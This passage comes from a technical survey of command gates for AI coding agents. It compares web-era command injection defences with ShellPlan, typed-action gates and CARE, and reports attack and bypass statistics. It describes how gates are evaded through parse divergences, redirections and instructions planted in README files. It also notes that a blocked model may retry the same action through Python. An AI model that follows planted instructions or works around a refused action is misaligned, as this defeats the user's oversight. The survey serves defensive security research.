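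Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, disagreed that an input is an attack because it changes the structure. If a web application expects a number and the attacker enters a function call, the call can fill a single parse-tree node, so SQLCheck may accept it. SQLCheck can also reject harmless input. For example, if an application joins a filename and an extension from two form fields into one quoted string, neither input fills a node alone, so SQLCheck can reject them.

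The policy *U* could exclude function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubted that an engineer would know which forms to permit. The forms that should be permitted may also differ from one part of a query to another. Their own definition treats an input as an attack if any part of it falls outside a finished value, such as a number or a quoted string.

### What happens when the model writes everything

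When an agent runs a shell command, the model's text *i* is the entire command line. The formula shrinks to

*q* = *i*

There are no constants left to represent a programmer's intention. Since the root of the syntax tree always covers the whole input, the verdict depends entirely on which forms *U* permits. Here is how the definition would classify two commands from earlier sections:

| What *U* permits | `grep -r 'TODO' src \| wc -l` | `uniq names.txt unique-names.txt` |
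|---|---|---|
| Any command line | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Single commands, but not pipelines | Attack | Not an attack |
| Single words | Attack | Attack |

None of these policies correctly separates the harmless search from the command that can overwrite a file. The middle one treats the search as unsafe and the other command as safe. Ray and Ligatti's definition doesn't separate them either. It counts any input that isn't a finished value as an attack, and a command is never a finished value, so every command from a model would be an attack.

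The user's request is a poor substitute for the missing template. A question such as "How many TODO comments remain?" has no syntax tree to compare with a command, and many different commands would answer it. Claude Code's auto mode does compare actions with what the user asked for, but it relies on a second model's judgement, which can be wrong.

The advice to pass arguments separately gives little protection when the harness starts Bash, because Bash runs the command line it receives as a program. The harness can follow the advice fully by passing that whole command line as one argument, and no special character in it can create another argument.

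MITRE's entry for CWE-78 includes a case closer to an agent, in which an application accepts input that selects the whole command and passes that command to the operating system. MITRE suggests that the programmer never meant outsiders to have access to the command but overlooked a way for them to supply it. This partly fits coding agents, whose developers intend the model to write commands but may not have considered everyone whose text the model will read.

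### The two settings compared

| Stage | Web application | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of input | One value from a form, a cookie or a request header | A whole command, from a model that has read the user's request and other people's files |
| Parsing | The application knows where the value begins and ends | The gate parses a shell language, and Bash parses the text again |
| Validation | Length, characters and range of one value | Programs, options, operands, paths, variables and redirections |
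| Spawning | A library call, or a fixed program with separate arguments | Usually a shell that receives the whole line |
| Confinement | A service account with few privileges | The developer's account, sometimes with a sandbox |
| Testing | Crafted requests, and tools that trace input through the source code | Comparison of the gate with the shell, and repeated trials of the whole agent |
| Who writes the policy | The application's developers | The vendor, the user and sometimes an employer or the project's maintainers |

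In the web column, each stage can rely on the one before it. The application knows where the filename begins and ends, so it can check the characters and then pass the filename to a fixed program as one argument. The agent's gate has to work out the structure of the command before it can check anything, and a mistake there affects all the later stages.

Testing also differs. OWASP's *Testing for Command Injection (OTG-INPVAL-013)* describes a tester who tries to inject a command through a web request. If the command runs, the application has a flaw. An agent is supposed to run commands, so its tester needs a policy that defines which ones should not run. Li therefore had to define permitted and prohibited effects before counting violations.

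MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective at finding argument injection. The tools look for a path from outside input to a function that starts a program. Every coding agent contains such a path by design, so the tools would flag the agent's main feature. MITRE also warns that these tools may not recognize when a program validates its input properly, so they might not help much with the gate either.

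The advice on error messages also conflicts with what coding agents need. MITRE recommends giving users as little detail as possible, because attackers can use the details to refine their next attempt. But a coding agent can't repair a failing test without the detailed error, so a hijacked model also gets detailed feedback on each failed attempt.

The application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach an application, is probably the conventional control most similar to a command gate. MITRE rates these firewalls as moderately effective. It recommends them when nobody can fix the application, as an emergency measure, or as one protection among several. Attackers may get past a firewall with malformed input that the application still processes, much as some commands get past a gate that parses them differently from Bash. Agent vendors have made this kind of check a permanent part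 of their designs.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an older case in which a program misused its access on someone else's behalf. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler that could write debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

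The compiler had permission to change that file, although the user did not. It had authority from both the user and the company, and the operating system could not determine which authority it was using when it opened the file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The web server in the first example is also a confused deputy, because it can run programs for visitors who have no account on the machine.

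An agent that follows instructions in a README file also fits the description, because it can access the developer's files and the README's author can't.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the billing file along with the file's name, and the user didn't have that permission. Capabilities help with an agent to the extent that a developer can give it only what a task needs, such as one directory and a login for one repository.

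But a harness can't easily tell whose request a command serves. SQLCheck's markers can stay with a visitor's input because the application copies that text into the query. MITRE recommends a similar technique, taint tracking, which labels data from outside and stops a program from using it in a command until the program has checked it. A model reads the user's request and the README together and writes new text, so labels on the input don't carry over to the output. A harness could label everything the model writes after reading an untrusted file, but in most projects it would soon be labelling every command.

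Capabilities also don't prevent misuse of permissions the task needs. For example, an agent with permission to push to a repository can push the wrong changes.

### An earlier generation of gates

In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Tal Garfinkel described the problems of security tools that intercept system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Such a tool pauses each call, compares it with a policy and then lets it continue or blocks it. Garfinkel had worked on one of these tools, Janus, and drew on its bugs. His categories fit command gates surprisingly well:

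| Problem | In tools that intercept system calls | In coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the system's behaviour incorrectly | The tool's record of open files no longer matches the kernel's | The gate's parser disagrees with Bash |
| Missing an indirect route | A confined program gets at a resource through another process | The harness starts Git without consulting the gate |
| Race conditions | Another process changes a link after the check | A directory becomes a link while the user reads the prompt |
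| Permitting the wrong part of a complex interface | A permitted call has the same effect as a blocked one | A denylist blocks `cat` but not programs that copy files |
| Side effects of a refusal | A program fails to give up its privileges and carries on with them | A model tries the same action through Python |

Garfinkel's tools had simpler input than gates that check Bash commands. A system call arrives as a number with a few arguments, so there are no quotation marks or substitutions to interpret. Since those tools still made these mistakes, it isn't surprising that Bash gates make them too.

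The vendors also can't easily claim that nobody could have expected these failures, because Garfinkel's paper had been public for about twenty years when the first coding agents appeared. Garfinkel still considered interception workable, and recommended designs that avoid keeping a second copy of the kernel's state, since the two copies can come to differ.

### What carries over

Passing arguments separately is still the right choice for every command the harness builds itself. The OpenCode flaw, in which a web address reached PowerShell without proper quoting, was ordinary command injection, and following the cheat sheet would have prevented it.

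Complete mediation means checking every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975 as a basic principle of secure design. In an agent, it applies to start-up calls, hooks, plug-ins and MCP servers as well as the commands the model proposes.

MITRE also advises validating data after combining it from different sources, because parts that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Cursor's approval system didn't follow this advice when it let one command set a variable and then checked the next command without taking that variable into account.

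Of the conventional security principles, least privilege needs the least adjustment for coding agents. A process that can't read the developer's private keys can't leak them, regardless of who wrote the command. But narrow privileges are harder to maintain for a coding agent than for a web application, which has a fixed job. An agent may edit text in the morning and deploy a service in the afternoon, so the developer has to change its privileges from task to task, and many won't bother unless the product makes it easy.

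Differential testing, in which a tester gives two programs the same input and compares the results, is more useful for agents than for most web applications. Li used it to compare gates with Bash. But each test covers only the shell versions and environments it includes, so a vendor has to repeat it for each platform.

Replaying past flaws takes even less effort. Developers routinely add a test for each bug they fix. They can also turn advisories for one agent into tests for its competitors, since all of them have to interpret the same shell. The attacks that Li replayed got past several gates whose developers could have read the advisories. Passing such a test proves little, because a developer can block the exact published command without fixing the underlying mistake. A good test set therefore includes variations of each attack.

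### What does not carry over

An agent can only partly follow OWASP's first recommendation, which is to avoid running commands. Many harnesses offer their own functions for reading, searching and editing files, which removes some uses of the shell, including the file listing in the web example. But an agent also has to run compilers, test suites and package managers, and no library function can replace a project's own tests.

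The set of commands isn't known in advance either. The programmer of the web form needs one program with one kind of argument, while a coding agent may need any tool a developer uses, including one added to the project yesterday. A fixed list covers the common inspection commands well enough, but someone or something has to decide about the rest while the agent works.

MITRE also describes a method called enforcement by conversion. The web form could offer numbered choices, each standing for one report, and reject any other number, so the visitor's text would never become part of a command. An agent can use this method for jobs that a team defines beforehand, such as "run the tests" or "build the release". But a model limited to such a menu couldn't investigate an unfamiliar bug, which often requires a command that nobody planned for.

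A web visitor whose filename fails a validation check sees an error and types another name, but a model may try to work around the error to complete its task. The harness therefore has to tell the model that a rule forbids the action, and should watch for attempts to do the same thing another way.

### How advisories label agent flaws

Public advisories usually assign each flaw a number from MITRE's CWE catalogue, which lets researchers count flaws by type. For agents, these numbers can be misleading. NVD's record shows that GitHub classified the early Claude Code flaw that leaked data through lookup tools as CWE-78, which covers failures to neutralize special characters in OS commands. But the cause was an overly broad allowlist, which CWE-183 matches more closely. CWE-184 covers incomplete denylists.

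CVE-2025-66032, the later flaw in the same list of safe commands, has a different CWE number. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under CWE-77, the broad class of command injection that includes CWE-78 and CWE-88. MITRE's *CWE-77* recommends using this class only in limited situations and after careful review. The choice may be defensible here because the eight bypasses behind the CVE had several causes. But someone searching for CWE-78 would find the earlier flaw and miss this one.

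MITRE notes that some people use "OS command injection" only for attacks that add a separator to an existing command. Others use it for any attack that runs commands of the attacker's choosing, including one that plants a program where the system will find it by name. MITRE also says that the distinction between command injection and argument injection needs more research.

Some flaws never receive a number. OpenCode's developer fixed the PowerShell flaw without requesting one, and Anthropic rejected the report about symbolic links as outside its threat model. A count by weakness type therefore leaves out some disputed cases, and the old categories often fit those cases worst.

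Li's causes are more useful to a developer fixing a flaw. A parse divergence requires a change to the parser, a utility divergence requires better rules about a program's arguments, and a confinement divergence requires the harness to keep the sandbox on. All three could appear in an advisory as "command injection".

### Old bugs or a new setting?

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of the ten main threats to AI agents, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025). The fifth is unexpected code execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as agents generating or running unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review". MITRE defines CWE-78 by how a program builds a command, while OWASP's entry concerns the controls around a command that may have been unsafe from the start.

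In the blog post *OWASP just published an AI agent security cheat sheet. Good*, akulakov, a web developer with over twenty years' experience, argues that OWASP found nothing new. Most of its advice for agents, such as least privilege and distrust of outside input, is familiar from web security. akulakov still welcomes the document because it gives the industry a common baseline. SC Media reports a different emphasis from OWASP itself, which warned that the security model for traditional applications doesn't translate cleanly to autonomous software.

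Trail of Bits describes filtering commands to secure them as a long-familiar game of whack-a-mole, but adds that the industry has never had to secure anything like an AI agent.

The argument that coding agents suffer from old bugs is strong where the flaw is an ordinary programming mistake. Unquoted addresses, unchecked links and unverified plug-in versions all have known fixes that don't depend on the model, so vendors can't reasonably blame them on the novelty of AI.

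We think commands written by the model are a new setting, because the defense that worked best elsewhere has no equally reliable equivalent for a model's context. Database programmers can largely prevent injection by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that the database never treats a value as part of the query. A harness can label a README file as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The attacker needs no special characters, only a sentence that sounds like part of the job, and the resulting command may be one that the user would have approved at another time.

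## Can the agent execute exactly what it has checked?

ShellPlan, Li's replacement gate, runs commands without a shell, so the gate and the shell can't parse a command differently. It translates the command line once into a data structure called a plan, checks the plan against the rules, and starts the programs in it directly through `execve`.

A harness could also avoid the shell by asking the model for argument vectors, but existing agents send Bash command lines. ShellPlan therefore accepts ordinary Bash text, although it supports only part of the language and escalates the rest.

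### From a command line to a plan

ShellPlan's compiler either produces a plan or escalates the line and gives a reason. A plan P has one of five forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Run one command |
| P₁ ; P₂ | Run P₁, then P₂ |
| P₁ && P₂ | Run P₂ only if P₁ succeeds |
| P₁ \|\| P₂ | Run P₂ only if P₁ fails |
| P₁ \| P₂ | Run both and feed the output of P₁ into P₂ |

Each command has three parts:

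c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

A holds any variables set for this command alone, w₀ is the program's name, the other words are its arguments, and R lists its redirections. An argument may contain plain text, variables, filename patterns or, in place of a command substitution, a smaller plan. The program's name must be plain text, so a line that computes the name from a variable escalates. This rules out many of the disguises that Adversa AI used.

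For the TODO search, the plan is c₁ | c₂, with

c₁ = ⟨∅, `grep -r TODO src`, ∅⟩ and c₂ = ⟨∅, `wc -l`, ∅⟩

ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan, including nested ones, against five conditions:

1. The policy permits the program, and it is not an interpreter such as Python or a program like `xargs` that starts others.
2. If ShellPlan has a specification for the program, the options and operands fit it.
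3. The command sets only variables for language, time zone and display.
4. Its redirections stay within the permitted places. Under a read-only policy, output can go only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.
5. If Git runs in a pipeline, nothing running beside it writes to a file through a redirection or lacks a specification. Otherwise another program could change the repository's settings after ShellPlan had checked them.

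If the plan passes, ShellPlan connects the pipes and expands the variables and patterns itself, instead of leaving that to Bash. It then checks each finished argument vector again before starting the program. For `wc -w $DOCS`, this second check covers the actual filenames, which a gate that reads only the command text doesn't have. If `DOCS` holds `*.txt`, ShellPlan stops, because it doesn't support patterns that come from an unquoted variable.

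The final check comes just before each program starts, so a command line can stop partway through. In a plan of the form P₁ ; P₂, P₁ may already have run when P₂ fails its check.

The specifications cover 20 programs, including `find`, `sed` and six read-only Git subcommands. ShellPlan first tries a `sed` script on empty input in `sed`'s restricted mode, then uses the same mode for the real run. Developers can allow programs without a specification, such as `make`, but nothing limits what those programs do with their arguments.

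ShellPlan also leaves the sandbox alone. An approval can't switch it off, as an allow rule does in Codex.

### What the two theorems promise

Li's first theorem, single interpretation, has two parts. If the compiler escalates a line or the rules reject its plan, ShellPlan starts none of the line's commands and opens none of its redirection targets. If the rules accept the plan, no part of the line's text reaches a shell, and every process that ShellPlan itself starts is either a command from the plan that has passed its final checks or one of a few fixed probes that inspect `sed` and Git.

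The theorem doesn't guarantee that ShellPlan interprets Bash correctly. But if ShellPlan misinterprets a line, it runs the same interpretation it checked. The user may get the wrong output, whereas with an ordinary gate the same mistake could start a program that nobody approved.

The second theorem, effect containment, limits what an accepted plan can do if all its programs have specifications. The only processes that run are the commands in the plan, the probes, and helpers named in trusted configuration. The only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from `sort`, an index that Git refreshes when it reports changes, and any files the helpers write.

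It rests on two assumptions:

- **A1.** Li's threat model holds, so everything outside the workspace is trustworthy, including the inherited environment variables.
- **A2.** A program whose arguments fit its specification reads its options as the specification expects, writes no other files and starts no other programs, apart from the exceptions above.

The theorem relies mostly on assumption A2, which comes close to assuming the conclusion for a single program. The theorem extends this to pipelines, nested commands and redirections. This is still useful because a person can audit 20 programs but not an unlimited number of possible command lines. Li audited Git's settings as well as the options, running nine subcommands with each of the 85 settings that ShellPlan permits. None of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

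Neither theorem limits which files a permitted program may read, so an agent could still use `cat` to display a private key. Li's threat model excludes the theft of secrets. Readers also can't check the full proofs yet, because the paper includes only sketches. Li plans to release the rest with the code.

### Three commands and their results

The first is the `uniq` command that overwrites its second file. ShellPlan's specification allows `uniq` only one operand, so the gate reports too many operands and escalates the line before anything starts. If no reviewer is available, the escalation amounts to a refusal.

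The second is harmless:

`cd src && grep -rn 'def' .`

It enters the directory `src` and lists every line there that contains "def". ShellPlan escalates it too, because `cd` changes the directory where later commands run and the compiler doesn't track that. The model can get the same lines by naming the directory in the search, as in `grep -rn 'def' src`. Li suggests tracking the working directory in a later version.

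ShellPlan admits the third command but gets it wrong:

`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

In Bash, the nested `cat` reads the text from the pipe, so the line prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gives nested commands an empty input, so the same line prints only `test=`. No unapproved program runs and no file changes, so both theorems hold. But an agent relying on the output could wrongly conclude that there was no text.

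Li tested ShellPlan's agreement with Bash but did not prove it. In recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, all 343 commands that Li compared matched Bash byte for byte. ShellPlan admitted 434 of the 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands with descriptions, and 407 of the 434 matched exactly. Most of the other 27 hit an output limit, were refused partway through or gave results that vary from run to run. One revealed the fault with nested input. Li had predicted in a protocol written beforehand that there would be no mismatches, and reports that the prediction failed.

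### How well it stops attacks

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of Li's 4,174 commands with prohibited effects. A gate that escalated every command would get the same score, so how often a gate escalates harmless commands matters as much. ShellPlan escalated 12 (7.5%) of the 161 read-only commands on Li's prepared list, and Mistral Vibe, the closest competitor among the strict gates, escalated more than twice as many. ShellPlan wrongly allowed none of the 316 commands that do more than read.

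The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li wrote both the gate and most of the tests, and added the specifications after an early version failed many of the tests involving misused inspection programs. ShellPlan also admitted none of eight held-out examples from a public catalogue of misused programs. This is a fairer test because those examples played no part in the design, and the result is encouraging, but eight examples is very few.

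Li also compared four defences with agents running complete tasks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones under every defence, for 760 runs. Six of the harmless tasks were standard development work, and the other four asked for Bash features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the models would find another way.

All three gates had the same rules, which allowed 15 inspection commands and denied `rm`, `curl` and `sudo`. No one was available to approve escalated commands, so they didn't run. The agent could try again or use a separate tool for reading files. One of the gates was a second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which checked each command over the network.

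| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 53 | 40 | 0 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 2.11 ms |
| A model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's gate barely reduced the attacks and cost eight standard tasks, so it did worse than ShellPlan on both counts. (The difference of four standard tasks between the two gates could easily be chance.)

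The judge is a stronger alternative. It stopped most of the attacks and completed 87 of the 100 harmless tasks, compared with ShellPlan's 74. The delay of six seconds per task may also be tolerable, since the agent already has to wait for its own model. The 95% confidence intervals for the two attack success rates overlap slightly, at 3.1 to 13.8% for the judge and 0 to 4.1% for ShellPlan. But an attacker can try to manipulate the judge, and it may give a different answer the next time it checks the same command.

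A further test gave each model 25 attack tasks built around ways to evade a gate. No attack succeeded in 250 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 146 successes without a gate and 39 with OpenCode's gate. All 39 used a redirection to write to a file, which OpenCode's rules don't cover. A rule about redirections might have let OpenCode stop every attack too, at least on these tasks. In this test, Li ran ShellPlan separately from the other gates, on a second machine with the same settings.

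### The work it stops

ShellPlan completed 74 of the 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without a gate. The loss fell mainly on the smaller models:

| Models | Harmless tasks completed without a gate | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Four smaller or mid-tier models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The frontier models completed all 36 of their standard tasks under ShellPlan. When ShellPlan escalated a command, they usually found another way to do the job. Across all ten models, ShellPlan escalated something in 54 harmless runs, and the agents still finished the task in 36 of them. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop would therefore have many more tasks fail under ShellPlan than one who uses a frontier model.

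These tasks may not be typical of real work, so the 60 recorded sessions that Li replayed are a useful check. In the SWE-bench Verified sessions, ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 steps that only read data (75.2%), slightly more than Codex's gate. In the OpenHands sessions, it admitted none of 108, because every command there began with `cd`.

That zero is due to one missing feature and is weak evidence about the rest of the design. Across all 60 sessions, `cd` caused 130 of the 221 escalations of read-only steps. A harness could also pass the working directory as a separate setting, so that the model doesn't need `cd`. Still, a team would find the current version unusable with OpenHands.

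ShellPlan also helps little with commands that change files. Under a policy that permits writing in the workspace, it protected all eight targets in Git's metadata but allowed only two of 20 ordinary file changes, or four under a broader policy. An agent would have to make most of its changes through the harness's own editing tool.

Test runs need broader permissions than the specifications provide. When Li added `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests, to the permitted programs, 44 of the 398 admitted steps had effects outside the read-only policy, all from `pytest`. With Codex's gate, the figure was 46 of 390. Executing the checked plan gives no extra protection here, because it doesn't limit what the tests do.

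Li also installed ShellPlan in Codex CLI in place of the built-in shell tool. Five attacks that had succeeded against unmodified Codex under a read-only setting now failed. But ShellPlan ran its commands outside Codex's sandbox. A developer would do better to keep both ShellPlan and the sandbox, especially for test runs.

### What earlier audits found

Li audited three successive versions of ShellPlan, using line-by-line review and automatically generated tests. The first audit found 15 separate faults, eight of which affected security. The second found 18 more, including six that affected security. Some let a command write outside the permitted area, and others let Git start an unexpected program.

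Li had catalogued such mistakes in eight other products and still made 14 in this one. This suggests the design is hard to implement, even for someone who knows the pitfalls. The theorems describe what a correct implementation does, and an assumption such as A2 can fail because of a single detail in one program.

The third audit tried 21 new attacks, and none succeeded against the read-only policy. With writing permitted, however, ShellPlan failed to recognize one unusual form of Git metadata and let commands change it. In a follow-up test of 52 commands, 20 caused Bash to run a planted program. ShellPlan never ran it, because other checks stopped it.

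The number of security faults fell from eight to six and then to this one. But the gate's record against the 4,174 commands is still only Li's claim, since Li designed the gate and is the paper's only author, and the paper reports no replication by anyone else. Li plans to publish the code after the disclosure period ends in late February 2027. Until then, outside researchers can't test the gate with attacks that Li didn't think of.

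### Requests without any shell text

A harness can also avoid parsing Bash by having the model submit a typed action instead of a command line. A typed action is a record with an operation from a fixed list, the full paths of the files involved, and arguments of known types. A record for deleting a file might contain the operation "delete" and one path, so the gate doesn't have to work out where the filename ends.

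*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a theorem that, with such a gate, no model output can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the authorization function denies, provided the function is correct and every action passes through it. The theorem is true but guarantees little, because the hard part is writing a correct function.

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested one such function on Linux. The gate bases its decision mainly on the file's real location, after following any links, and on what the action would do to the file. It gave the expected result in all 61 cases of a fixed test set, with and without a declaration of the files the action was meant to affect.

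A perfect score may only mean that the author tuned the rules to the test cases. To check how well the tests detect faults, Jing put 50 deliberate faults into the gate, one at a time, and ran the tests on each altered version. The tests caught 46. Three of the other four revealed gaps in the tests. For example, every test would still pass if `su`, which switches to another user's account, were missing from the list of privileged programs. Whether the tests caught the fourth depended on which files were on the machine. Few studies of gates check their tests this way.

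Jing then ran 65 shell scripts, eight of them harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the harmful scripts had a visible effect; with it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing expressed the same policy in AppArmor, an access control system built into Linux, eight of those 25 scripts still had a visible effect. AppArmor can limit a program to one directory, for instance, but it can't stop the program from destroying that directory. Eight harmless scripts are too few to show how often the gate would disrupt ordinary work.

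The scripts were shell text, so another component had to translate them into typed actions. When an earlier version of this translator failed to parse a broken script, it passed on an empty list of arguments, so the gate had nothing to deny. Typed actions avoid the parsing problem only if the model writes them directly. If it still writes Bash, the translator can misread a command just as a gate's parser can. In this experiment, the shell then ran the script's original text.

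Jing's gate also checks each statement separately, so a variable set in one statement doesn't affect how the gate checks the next. Cursor's approval system had the same gap. Jing's rules cover only files and programs, so the gate can't check what a network request sends. One person wrote both the rules and the tests, as with ShellPlan.

### When the file changes after approval

An action that passes a check can still be unsafe if something changes before it runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports this fault in an early version of the architecture, found in a companion study on Windows. The gate verified the request to run a file but not the file's contents, so an agent could replace the contents after the request was approved. In a live test, two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file.

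The corrected gate calculates a digest of the file, a short value that changes if any byte does, and stores it with the approval. The program that carries out the action calculates the digest again just before it runs the file. In the wider tests, adding this check raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. Each approval also works only once. ShellPlan makes a similar check on the files it opens for redirections.

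In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this kind of fault across 66 agent tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored files for changes, and merged the tool that checks something with the tool that uses it. Together these measures cut the share of executed runs with flaws only from 12% to 8%. Binding an approval to exact bytes looks more promising, although the two studies measured different things.

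The Windows study also measured how much each layer contributed, using 117 attack commands:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks command text | 43.6% |
| The full architecture | 30.8% |
| The full architecture and a sandbox | 7.7% |

Jing counted the verdict "ask" as an approval because the agent might approve its own request. This is stricter than Li's definition and makes the rates look worse. Even so, the sandbox removed three quarters of the attacks that the architecture had let through. It also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), mainly because its writable area was smaller than the gate's. The gate refused none of them.

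### Estimating a command's risk instead

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a gate that estimates how dangerous a command looks. CARE rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by removing unusual quoting and decoding hidden text. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of program, the paths involved, matches with 139 known risky patterns, and the structure of the line. The total is a weighted sum:

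score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those at 0.35 or above. Between the two, it blocks a command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model. Take this command, which copies a finished build to a server:

`rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`

The command scores 0.40 for its program, because `rsync` uses the network, and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. The other two scores are zero, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the limit for blocking. The model classified the command as safe, and the command ran.

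If CARE allows a command, it forwards the command to the shell, so Bash parses it again. If CARE's own parser fails, the gate blocks the command immediately only if the command also contains a high-risk word. This is laxer than a fail-closed gate, but it means fewer interruptions.

On 549 test commands, CARE detected 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. It used the model for only 23 commands. Without the model, it detected the same share of dangerous commands, wrongly blocked 1.8% of harmless ones, and took 0.34 milliseconds. The model's only benefit was to keep CARE from blocking three harmless `rsync` commands, which is too few to rule out chance.

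In another test, adding the model let more attacks through. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands, then used a container to run the ones each gate allowed. Without a gate, 74.8% executed successfully. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.3%, but it rose to 52.5% with the model added, because the model allowed commands that the rules alone would have blocked. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it more likely to classify them as normal. Users who care most about safety would do better to leave the model out.

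Liu and colleagues also apply CARE's detection rates to a case where one command in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. On three other test sets, it wrongly blocked between 8% and 13% of the harmless commands, which would mean roughly 800 to 1,300 mistakes in the same 10,000.

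ShellPlan blocks harmless commands that it has no rule for, while CARE lets through dangerous commands that don't look dangerous enough. CARE also checks one command at a time, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. Liu and colleagues don't offer it as a replacement for a sandbox, but they have released their code, so other researchers can look for the commands CARE misses.
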